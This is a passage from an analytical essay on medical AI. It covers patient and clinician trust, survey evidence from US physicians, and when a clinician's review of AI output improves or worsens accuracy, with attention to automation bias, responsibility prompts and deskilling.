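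A hospital could use these definitions to study how its staff behave, but meeting them doesn't give patients what Baier was describing. A patient who "trusts" software in the sense of not checking it still has nobody who recognises that dependence and tries to honour it. Whether we call this trust is partly a choice of words, but the word we choose doesn't change whether the patient has such a person.

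### Is reliability all that a patient needs?

Mainz argues that even if Hatherley is right that AI cannot be trustworthy, this is not a good reason to criticise medical AI. He compares it to criticising a beloved vintage sports car for not loving you back. He thinks we mostly care whether the output is accurate and consistent, although he adds that we should also care about problems such as bias. In his view, practitioners are obliged to follow an algorithm's recommendations if, all things considered, it consistently does better than they do.

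This argument is convincing for many tasks. Most patients would probably choose software that finds nearly every tumour over a devoted radiologist who misses twice as many, and that would be a sensible choice. A doctor's goodwill is valuable partly because it usually leads to better care. When it doesn't, patients lose out by insisting on it.

A patient can rarely check for herself whether an AI tool works on people like her, or whether it still works after the latest update, so she has to trust whoever says it does. Proven reliability may therefore remove the need to trust the person reading her X-ray, but she still has to trust the people who tested the tool.

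An AI tool's accuracy can also depend on what patients say. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed a pharmacist who described patients who don't mention the herbal treatments they take because they don't think of them as medicine. Software with no question about herbs cannot warn of an interaction with them. These patients weren't hiding anything out of distrust, but patients who don't trust anyone involved may hold back something embarrassing, which would make the tool's results less accurate. Some patients might instead tell a machine things they would never tell a doctor, so using an AI tool could either increase or reduce what patients disclose.

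Mainz also rejects Hatherley's claim that trusting a clinician creates a moral obligation. In his counterexample, a clinician and his patient are both Jehovah's Witnesses. The clinician tells the patient he will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. The patient refuses, trusts the clinician not to tell his wife about the option, and dies. Mainz finds it implausible that the clinician had a moral obligation to keep quiet. Many people would disagree, because they regard confidentiality as a moral duty as well as a legal one.

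Even if Mainz is right about that case, Hatherley could give up the claim without weakening his argument much. A doctor owes careful treatment to an unconscious patient who has never met her and so cannot trust her. The duty comes from her role and the patient's need. Software cannot owe anyone careful treatment, whatever the source of such duties.

### What US physicians told the AMA

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) provides evidence of how clinicians regard AI tools, which the philosophical arguments do not. It covers 1,692 US physicians, who took part between 15 January and 2 February 2026, though not all of them answered every question.

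None of the published results directly measures physicians' trust in AI, but several come close. Seventy-six percent of physicians said AI tools give them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. Thirty-seven percent were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in their work, and another 40% were equally excited and concerned. This is cautious approval, but a physician could easily find a tool advantageous without trusting it.

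The headline figure for use needs some care. The survey's summary puts the share of physicians who currently use AI at over 80%, but its detailed results describe the same 81% as "any awareness or use". The answers break down like this:

| Physicians' answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at least one listed AI application in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which AI applications their practice offers | Not an option | 18% | 9% |
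| No AI use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

The 81% is the sum of the 72% who named an application that they use and the 9% who weren't sure what their practice offers. Some of the unsure physicians may use AI without realising it, but they did not say so, which makes 72% the better figure for use. The claim that use has doubled since 2023 compares 81% with 38%. Counting only physicians who named an application, use rose from 38% to 72%, which is still nearly double. From 2024 to 2026, this share rose by 24 percentage points, while the combined figure rose by 15. The list of applications also grew from 15 to 17, which may account for a little of the increase.

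The survey also contains two very different figures for concern about losing skills because of AI, 28% and 88%. Physicians rated their concern on a scale from 1 to 5, and 28% chose 4 or 5 for their own skills. That share was 35% among physicians with less than ten years in practice and 21% among those with more than thirty. Physicians worried most about trainees, with 70% choosing 4 or 5 for current medical students and residents. The 88% includes everyone who was at least mildly concerned, and it appears to cover the skills of colleagues and trainees as well, although the American Medical Association does not explain how it combined the answers.

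Physicians also rated what would help them adopt AI tools, and 88% considered it important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. 86% wanted their own practice or hospital and the supplier of its records system to guarantee data privacy. Recommendations from leaders or colleagues mattered much less. Among possible regulations, physicians most often ranked clear liability rules first. They were also more worried about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution (71%) than with tools it provides (42%). Like their patients, physicians cannot verify most of these protections themselves, and their answers suggest that their confidence in a tool depends largely on who has tested it and who takes responsibility for it.

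### Using a tool without trusting it

A second US survey has a much gloomier headline, that clinicians use AI but do not trust it. *Survey* (2026), from epocrates, which sells a medical reference app, covers 519 clinicians. About seven in ten use AI at work, and 82% of all respondents, including 89% of those who use AI, "cited lack of trust as a problem".

The headline goes further than that phrase. A clinician who calls lack of trust a problem may mean that she distrusts AI, that her colleagues do, or that her patients do. Lack of trust is also not the same as distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is possible to neither trust nor distrust someone, and many clinicians may feel that way about a tool they have used for six months.

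Researchers do not agree on what trust means. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* cites an analysis that collected more than 300 definitions from psychology, sociology and economics. Some researchers treat trust as a belief or a feeling, others as a willingness to be vulnerable, and others as the act of relying on something. Only the last definition implies that a clinician who uses AI every day trusts it, even if she says in a survey that she does not.

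Still, people who use AI cite lack of trust more often than people who don't. If seven in ten respondents use AI and 89% of them cite lack of trust, the share among non-users must be roughly two thirds. Users have seen a tool invent a reference or garble a note, so they know what can go wrong. In the same survey, 52% of users said that AI improves their ability to support patients. Since 89% and 52% add up to 141%, at least 41% of users must have given both answers.

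Clinicians can use AI without trusting it because they mostly use it where they can check its output. In the epocrates survey, 57% of users used it to write notes and charts, 54% for research or literature review and 44% to support clinical decisions. Similarly, the AMA's figures show that 39% of physicians use AI to summarise research and standards of care, while only 17% use it to assist diagnosis. Mindy Lee, a paediatric endocrinologist at Stanford quoted in the epocrates article, reviews everything her AI scribe writes and compares this to signing off junior doctors' notes. She can use the scribe every day without trusting it, as long as she has time to read what it produces.

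Some clinicians, like the customers of Baier's shop, may have little choice about using an AI tool. If a hospital builds the tool into its records system, or sets a schedule that nobody could meet without it, staff will use it whatever they think of it, so their use is very weak evidence of trust.

For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 people at one English hospital trust, including 28 clinicians. Interviewees praised AI for speeding up diagnosis, but half of the participants warned against over-reliance or wanted a human to review the output before anyone acted on it. A senior nurse said that if she didn't use her own judgement, she would be "just blindly following an algorithm". A biomedical scientist said the team began to double-check the software's results after finding that it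 under-read certain cell abnormalities in patients from minority groups. This is close to calibrated reliance, because the staff had found a weakness in the tool and adjusted for it.

Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals in Jordan between November 2025 and February 2026. A senior cardiologist wanted evidence that a tool worked on his hospital's own patients before he would fully trust it. A neurologist trusted AI more to recognise patterns in images than to work out why a patient had stopped taking a medicine. Another participant said, "Flagging creates a conversation. Prescribing closes it." For that reason, they were happy for AI to flag an abnormal heart tracing but not to choose a drug.

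Less experienced clinicians were often keener on AI. An emergency doctor in his second year of practice said that an AI that reminded him of a possible blood clot in the lung would be like "having a silent supervisor". But 17 of the 22 participants worried that AI would be wrong and sound certain. A surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake often shows, for instance in a skipped examination or an uncertain voice. People use such signs to decide how far to rely on a colleague, and a fluent AI answer may give none of them. Less experienced doctors are also the least able to tell when the AI is wrong.

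An oncology nurse said she cannot evaluate an algorithm herself, so her trust depends on whether the people responsible for the hospital trust it. She is trusting her managers and relying on the tool, much as the AMA's physicians seem to do when they ask for a trusted body to validate AI tools. Her confidence is reasonable if the managers have tested the tool, but it has little basis if they have mainly taken the vendor's word.

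Clinicians also say they want to know why a tool produced its answer. At the English trust, software flagged an odd pattern in a patient's red blood cells that suggested a rare anaemia. It gave no reason, so staff had to investigate by hand. A senior doctor there asked how he could explain an alert to a patient if he couldn't see the logic behind it. Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026), in *Bridging perspectives*, found that healthcare professionals and AI experts in Finland both stressed transparency as a way to build trust, though they interviewed only nine people. Explanations may well make clinicians more comfortable with a tool, but interviews cannot show whether they help clinicians notice when the tool is wrong.

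Clinicians who say they verify all of an AI tool's advice may check it less carefully at the end of a long shift. Researchers can measure how often clinicians follow wrong advice only by giving them some in experiments.

### Who answers the survey and who publishes it

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture because people choose whether to take part. If half of 1,000 physicians use AI, and 20% of users but only 10% of non-users answer a survey about it, the survey will include 100 users and 50 non-users. The researchers would then conclude that 67% of physicians use AI. A larger sample would not help if the same imbalance remained. The AMA does not give a response rate, so it is hard to judge how much this might affect its results. The epocrates article does not explain how the company found its 519 clinicians or exactly what it asked them.

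The interview studies have the same problem on a smaller scale. At the English trust, 40 of the 58 people invited took part, and Nouis and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong views may have been more likely to accept. If half of the participants warned against over-reliance or wanted human review, the share among all 58 could be anywhere from 34% to 66%, depending on what the other 18 thought. Some of the paper's percentages are also puzzling. It reports that 16 participants, or 66.7%, complained of missing explanations for rare conditions, but 16 out of 40 is 40%. In Jordan, many participants described how they expected to use AI, not how they already used it. Such interviews are useful for learning clinicians' reasons, but they can't reliably show how many clinicians share them.

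The publisher's interests can also matter. A company that sells medical reference information may benefit if clinicians think AI answers need checking against a reliable source. The AMA represents physicians, who would gain from clearer limits on their liability and a say in which tools their hospitals buy. These interests do not make the figures false, but are more likely to influence which questions an organisation asks and which answers it puts in the headline. Both organisations chose headlines that overstate their data. Comparisons within one survey, such as between users and non-users, are probably somewhat more reliable than the overall levels, because many of the same biases affect both groups.

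### What patients trust

Patients seem to trust AI largely because they trust the people who use it. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports interviews with patients at an institution that used AI in diagnosis. They explained their trust by citing earlier good experiences with healthcare, the expertise of the staff and the fact that professionals remained accountable. When asked about AI, one man described his hernia operation, new knee joint and shoulder treatment, and concluded that the hospital had very skilful people. This is all evidence about the people who chose the software rather than the software itself, and he reasonably assumed that they would choose well.

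Lancaster University's *configuring ethical ai in healthcare* makes a related point against Hatherley. Patients trust the person wearing the stethoscope, not just anyone in the room. Equipment and professional role are already part of what they trust, so adding another tool need not weaken the relationship. This is fair, but the stethoscope reassures patients because they believe its wearer knows how to use it. A doctor who could not explain or question an AI's recommendation would give them less reason for trust.

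These findings don't show that patients will keep trusting a doctor once they learn that she uses AI. The prostate patients already thought well of their hospital, and people with worse experiences of healthcare might react differently. To measure the effect of telling patients, researchers would have to choose at random which ones to tell, then compare how much the two groups trust the doctor. They would also have to study each use of AI separately, because a patient might welcome software that writes the notes but object to software that suggests the diagnosis. The Wisconsin patients' favourable view of clinicians who used an AI scribe suggests that AI can sometimes help the relationship.

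Physicians in the AMA survey were most concerned about patient privacy and the patient–physician relationship. More of them expected AI to help the relationship than to harm it, but for privacy more expected harm.

How patients find out that AI was used in their care may matter as much as the AI itself. If a doctor says that she used software to help read a scan and explains why she agrees with it, her patient can ask questions and decide what to make of the answer. A patient who learns only months later that software shaped the diagnosis may feel betrayed, even if the diagnosis was correct. On Baier's account that reaction makes sense, because the patient objects to the doctor's silence rather than the software's accuracy.

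Patients also often don't tell their doctors that they use AI. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians believed most of their patients probably use AI for health questions, but only 8% said most of their patients tell them so, and 29% had never heard it from a patient. These are physicians' guesses about their patients, so the real numbers could be quite different. Nearly half of the physicians would rarely or never want patients to use AI to interpret pathology or radiology results, and a patient who suspects this has a reason not to mention it. If the patient doesn't mention it, the doctor cannot correct a wrong answer the patient has accepted.

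## Human oversight: when a clinician's check makes the result better or worse

Clinicians who use an AI tool without fully trusting it usually plan to check its output, and regulators often require them to. A clinician can improve the result by correcting the tool's mistakes, or make it worse by changing correct answers. Whether patients benefit depends on how often each happens.

### What a reviewer needs

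Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a signature alone would not count. Reviewers have to recognise when something is wrong and have enough control to change it. An organisation that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates only an illusion of control.

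To catch the cancer in the invented X-ray case, the radiologist would have needed competence, information, time, authority and a judgement of her own.

A competent reviewer can do the task in the cases where the tool fails, but those cases are often hard for people too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined a model that gave good advice overall but did worse in complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the study, 228 physicians were given written descriptions of such complex cases. Without AI, the physicians chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions. Reviewers like these would probably miss many of the model's errors, however carefully they looked.

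A reviewer also needs information that the tool's answer does not contain, such as the image, the referral and earlier scans. Even then, some failures don't show up in any single case. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis, before anyone had independently evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot work out these rates. Someone has to examine many cases together, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

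A doctor may be formally allowed to overrule a tool but find it hard to do so in practice. If she can accept the tool's answer with one click but has to write a justification and phone a senior colleague to reject it, she may well accept answers she doubts. A manager who shortens the schedule can also take away the time she was given to check them.

Finally, the reviewer's judgement needs to be independent of the AI's answer. A radiologist who reads the AI's "no abnormality" before she looks at the image may see what she expects to see. If she agrees with the tool only because she read its answer first, her review does not make the result more accurate.

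### When a better AI makes the same reviewer harmful

Suppose that an AI tool gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but also spoils a share *f* of the outputs that were correct. The errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

**Final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore lowers it only if the share of outputs it corrects, *ed*, exceeds the share it makes wrong, (1 − *e*)*f*.

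In an invented example, a reviewer corrects 60% of a tool's errors and introduces errors into 1% of its correct outputs. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases with different tools, and then with a reviewer who introduces fewer errors.

| | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final errors | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong in 5% of cases, f = 1% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 295 | 2.95% |
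| AI wrong in 1% of cases, f = 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 | 1.39% |
| AI wrong in 1% of cases, f = 0.1% | 100 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0.50% |

With the weaker tool, the reviewer reduces the number of errors by about two fifths. With the better tool, she raises the error rate from 1% to 1.39%, although she works as well as before. She now has only 100 errors to find instead of 500, and 9,900 correct outputs to spoil instead of 9,500. Her review breaks even at an AI error rate of *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 1.6%.

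Even if the tool were perfect, the same reviewer would introduce errors in 1% of cases. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* describes a simulation with a similar result. When experienced clinicians who seldom defer to the AI were right only 70% of the time on their own, the team's error rate was at least 10%, however accurate the AI was.

The formula assumes that *d* stays the same as the tool improves, which is probably too optimistic. Developers tend to fix the easy errors first, and reviewers who rarely find a mistake may check less carefully. If the reviewer caught only 30% of the remaining errors, her review would make the results worse for any tool with an error rate below about 3.2%.

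However, the formula counts every error equally. Suppose the 60 errors she corrects are missed cancers and the 99 errors she introduces are unnecessary scans for healthy people. The error rate goes up, but most people would think the review worthwhile, since one missed cancer is surely worse than two unnecessary scans. A hospital should therefore compare the harm from both kinds of error as well as their number.

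A low *f* matters more as tools get better. A reviewer who never overrules the tool has an *f* of zero, but also a *d* of zero. The aim is to overrule the tool less often when it is right and at least as often when it is wrong. A hospital could ask reviewers to change an output only when they can name the evidence, such as a shadow on the image or a fact in the history that the tool did not have. It could have a second clinician confirm each reversal, although the second clinician would sometimes block a good correction. It could also tell reviewers later which of their reversals were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of 74 papers, found tentative evidence that teams did better in studies that gave people feedback on outcomes.

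Choosing the most expert reviewers may not be enough. Epocrates summarises an argument that physician supervision can lower accuracy, partly because 75% of studies of algorithmic advice found reluctance to follow it, and this reluctance is strongest among experts. Expertise may therefore raise both *d* and *f*. Clinical officers in the Penda trial also rarely followed the tool's red alerts in full, even though physicians later judged most of the advice sound.

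### Do clinicians and AI do better together?

Whether pairing a clinician with an AI improves accuracy depends on whether one compares the team with the clinician alone or with the AI alone. If the clinician alone is right in 75% of cases, the AI alone in 90%, and the two together in 85%, the team is ten percentage points more accurate than the clinician but five points less accurate than the AI.

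In an analysis of 52 studies, clinicians working with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to Hindustan Times, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same analysis more cautiously: AI can improve clinicians' performance, but teams that beat both members are uncommon, and the results vary with the clinician's expertise and with how the two work together. The seven-point gain is a good reason to give clinicians the tool, but it isn't evidence that the AI needs a clinician, because it doesn't compare the teams with AI alone.

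Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies. Of the 87 that compared people alone with people using AI, 76 reported a benefit. But among 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. Nearly half of these studies therefore could not show whether a human check improved on the AI's own answer, which a hospital needs to know before deciding whether to keep the check.

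*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, not limited to medicine, and its results fit the review formula well. Human-AI teams did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, when people were better than the AI, teams outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

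In one medical trial, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model that newer systems have long since surpassed, scored a median of 76% for their reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impressions, but they tested neither explanation.

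Later studies report somewhat better results for clinicians working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. But the trial did not establish that physicians with AI did better than the AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled such trials in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

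In some cases, review clearly helps. In a cardiology trial of Google's AMIE system, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of its responses. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists usually spotted the hallucinations, and those working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The trial did not directly test AMIE without a cardiologist, so it cannot give a value for *f*. But at a 6.5% rate, a reviewer who catches most of the significant hallucinations could spoil a fair number of correct answers and still improve the overall result.

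People and AI systems also tend to make different mistakes, which is the main reason to think a check could work. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of AI models outperformed 85% of human diagnosticians on average, but that people often knew the answer when the AI failed. Groups that combined several people with several models gave the most reliable diagnoses. Pooling answers differs from review because no single clinician has to decide whether to believe the AI. People often know enough to correct the AI, but that knowledge gets lost when one person sees the AI's answer and has to choose.

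Asking clinicians to make up their minds before they see the AI's answer might preserve that knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in the analysis of 52 studies, clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams whose members worked in sequence. Although a judgement made first is more independent, people may defend a diagnosis too stubbornly once they have written it down, which would raise *f* and could explain the result.

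### Following wrong advice

Automation bias lowers *d* because the reviewer accepts an error that she would have avoided without the tool. Researchers measure it by comparing how clinicians perform with wrong advice and with no advice.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised experiment on the treatment of acute respiratory failure. When 125 clinicians saw inaccurate AI predictions, their treatment decisions were significantly less accurate than those they made without AI. Both unnecessary treatment and missed treatment became more common. Withholding the inaccurate predictions from another 134 clinicians restored part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians still left too many patients untreated. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance, although clinicians who had used AI before did not show this effect.

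A missing warning can mislead reviewers in mammography too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The same mistake occurs in the invented X-ray case, where the tool reported nothing and the radiologist agreed.

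*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) measures two ways a reviewer can fail, by rejecting a model's correct answer or by deferring to its wrong one. With help from a language model, 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up the other 35.4% because the model disagreed.

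These figures allow a rough estimate of *d* and *f* for such physicians. If we generously assume that they start with the right answer whenever the model is wrong, *d* is about 65%. We also assume that they start with a wrong answer in 20% of the cases where the model is right. They reject the correct advice in about 36% of those cases, which makes *f* about 7%. Their review would then improve on the model's own answers only if the model was wrong in more than about 10% of cases. The 20% is invented, but the example shows that a realistic *f* on difficult questions could be much higher than 1%.

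Clinicians often ask for explanations and sources so that they can judge an AI's advice, but the same study casts doubt on whether citations help. With a supporting citation, physicians adopted the model's correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one, but resisted its wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Citations seem to have made physicians more willing to follow the model, whether or not it was right. Some of the difference could come from the questions, if the model cited sources more often for some kinds than for others.

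Other research on explanations is mixed. Strong and colleagues' review included 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that they made outputs easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that some formats overloaded people or led them to rely on the AI too much. Feedback may explain the conflict. In the reanalysis of 74 papers, explanations were associated with better team results when people also learned whether the AI had been right, and with worse results when they did not. Fluent explanations are persuasive, and without feedback readers cannot find out which ones were wrong.

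Some outputs are also harder to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its answer is harder to verify independently. A radiologist can look at a spot that software marks on a mammogram, but if the software gives a diagnosis, she may have to redo most of the reasoning to find a flaw.

Training does not reliably protect physicians either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* covers a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For some of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions on three of the cases, and this group scored significantly lower on reasoning than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

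Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Twelve of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real tool, so these figures don't show how many errors radiologists would miss in practice. The bias could be even larger with a more accurate tool, since months of correct answers would give radiologists more reason to stop checking.

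These problems also occur with human advice. The same review cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice impaired physicians' performance about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Unsure clinicians tend to rely on whatever advice they have. A hospital that replaced the AI with a confident senior colleague would face some of the same problem, though the colleague would probably not advise on every case.

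### Does telling physicians that they are responsible help?

Physicians might check more carefully if they know they will be held responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested the effect of responsibility in a randomised experiment.

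The researchers recruited 105 licensed physicians through an online platform in China and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96, with 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from the Chinese national licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses agreed, the physician moved on to the next case, but if they disagreed, the physician could revise the original diagnosis.

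The groups differed only in how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers. Physicians in one group had full responsibility, those in another shared it equally with the developers, and those in a control group were not told how it was divided. In the group with what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, the system reminded physicians of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

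| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility barely changed their accuracy, though the 95% confidence interval (8.9 points lower to 9.8 points higher than the control group) leaves open a moderate effect in either direction. Physicians who shared responsibility equally were less accurate, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.07). Their confidence also matched their accuracy significantly less well. Prompts at moments of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or slightly more than one extra correct diagnosis in ten cases.

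The groups did not differ significantly in their initial diagnoses, so the benefit came from what physicians did after they saw the AI's answer. The equal and dynamic groups both agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, but the dynamic group ended up with the highest accuracy and the equal group with the lowest. The prompts therefore probably helped physicians choose which diagnoses to revise, rather than just encouraging them to revise more.

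Liu and Wu suggest that people who share responsibility may leave some of the thinking to the AI, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. They did not measure whether the physicians felt less responsible, so this is only a possible explanation. The prompts may also have worked because they interrupted physicians at the right moment and made them think again, whatever the prompts said. No group received a neutral message, such as "please check this case again", to test this.

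With only 24 physicians in each group, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The physicians knew which rules applied to them, the cases were simulated, and nobody could sue them or be harmed by their mistakes. A real threat of liability might have more effect, or might make physicians defensive. Prompts could also lose their effect once a doctor has seen hundreds of them. The experiment compared groups of physicians with each other, so it does not show whether the best group improved on ChatGPT's own answers.

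Prompting physicians when they disagree with the AI also has limits. It cannot catch an error that both make, and it works only if the physician makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the X-ray case, the radiologist glanced at the image after the tool had cleared it and never formed her own view, so the system would not have prompted her.

The experiment suggests that a hospital can't make review effective just by telling clinicians they are responsible. The physicians who were told this performed no better, though telling them cost the platform nothing. Designing the software to interrupt them at a useful moment seems to have helped far more.

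### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

Doctors who rely on AI every day may also get worse at noticing what it misses, which would gradually lower *d*.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* appraises. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists began to use software that highlights possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

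Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before the doctors used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
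|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before. But the experienced doctors may still have got worse. Their confidence interval includes a 24% reduction in the odds of finding a growth, which would lower their detection rate from 28% to about 23%. That would be almost as large a drop as in Poland, although the two studies measured different things.

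The studies may also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital whose software breaks down for a month would have less to worry about than one that uses AI permanently, where reviewers would keep using it, as the Polish doctors did, and any loss could persist.

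Doctors who learn with AI from the start might even gain skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with detection software later performed better on some quality measures than those trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists. On present evidence, loss of skill is a reasonable worry but far from established.

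Even a modest loss of skill would weaken review. If *d* fell by about a fifth, as detection did in Poland, the reviewer in the first invented example would correct 47% of the AI's errors instead of 60%, and the final error rate would rise from 2.95% to about 3.6%. A hospital could watch for such a decline by having clinicians read a sample of cases without AI and tracking their performance.

### When the time saved goes to more cases

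A hospital that buys AI to get through more work may take away the time clinicians need to check its output well. Suppose a radiologist spends six minutes on each report. The tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and she corrects 60% of its errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs, so the final error rate is 2.95%. Her manager then asks her to double her output, which leaves three minutes for each report. If she now corrects only 20% of the errors and still wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs, the final error rate is 4.95%.

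The tool alone would have had an error rate of 5%. The hospital still pays a radiologist to review and sign every report, but her review has almost no effect. The department has doubled its output, and wrong reports per hour have more than tripled, from about 0.3 to 1. The change would still count as a success if judged by net time saved.

How quickly *d* falls with less time is uncertain. MedPath reproduces a trial registration that lists time limits and incentives for speed among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but this is an assumption, not a result. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which time pressure made people rely more on automation when matching faces, a much simpler task than diagnosis. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care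 tasks but took longer, which suggests that they needed time to get the benefit. Halving the time for a difficult check would probably do some harm, but the fall from 60% to 20% is only an illustration.

More output can also help patients. If thousands of X-rays are waiting for a report, a slower and more careful department leaves some cancers undetected for weeks. A manager could reasonably accept a slightly higher error rate to shorten the queue, but she would need to count the errors and admit that the radiologist's signature no longer represents as careful a check as it did when each report took six minutes.

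The same average of three minutes per report might do more good if the radiologist divided the time unevenly. Suppose the tool can identify the half of the reports that contains 80% of its errors, and the radiologist reviews only that half, for six minutes each. Fifty of every 1,000 reports start out wrong. She corrects 24 of the 40 errors in the half she reviews and introduces errors into about five correct reports. The ten errors in the other half remain. That leaves about 31 errors, or 3.1%, which is nearly as good as reviewing every report for six minutes and takes half the time.

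The plan depends on the tool predicting its own errors fairly well, which the hospital would have to test on its own patients. It also means that no radiologist looks at half of the images. For those patients the tool operates autonomously, and the hospital has to decide who is responsible for the ten errors in their images.

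## Responsibility and accountability: who can answer for a decision

If a radiologist reviews only the riskier half of the images, ten errors remain in the half that nobody looks at. Suppose one of them is a missed cancer, and the patient asks the hospital who is responsible. The patient may want to know what caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, whether anyone was at fault, or who owes them an explanation. The answer to each question may involve different people, and some questions may have no answer.

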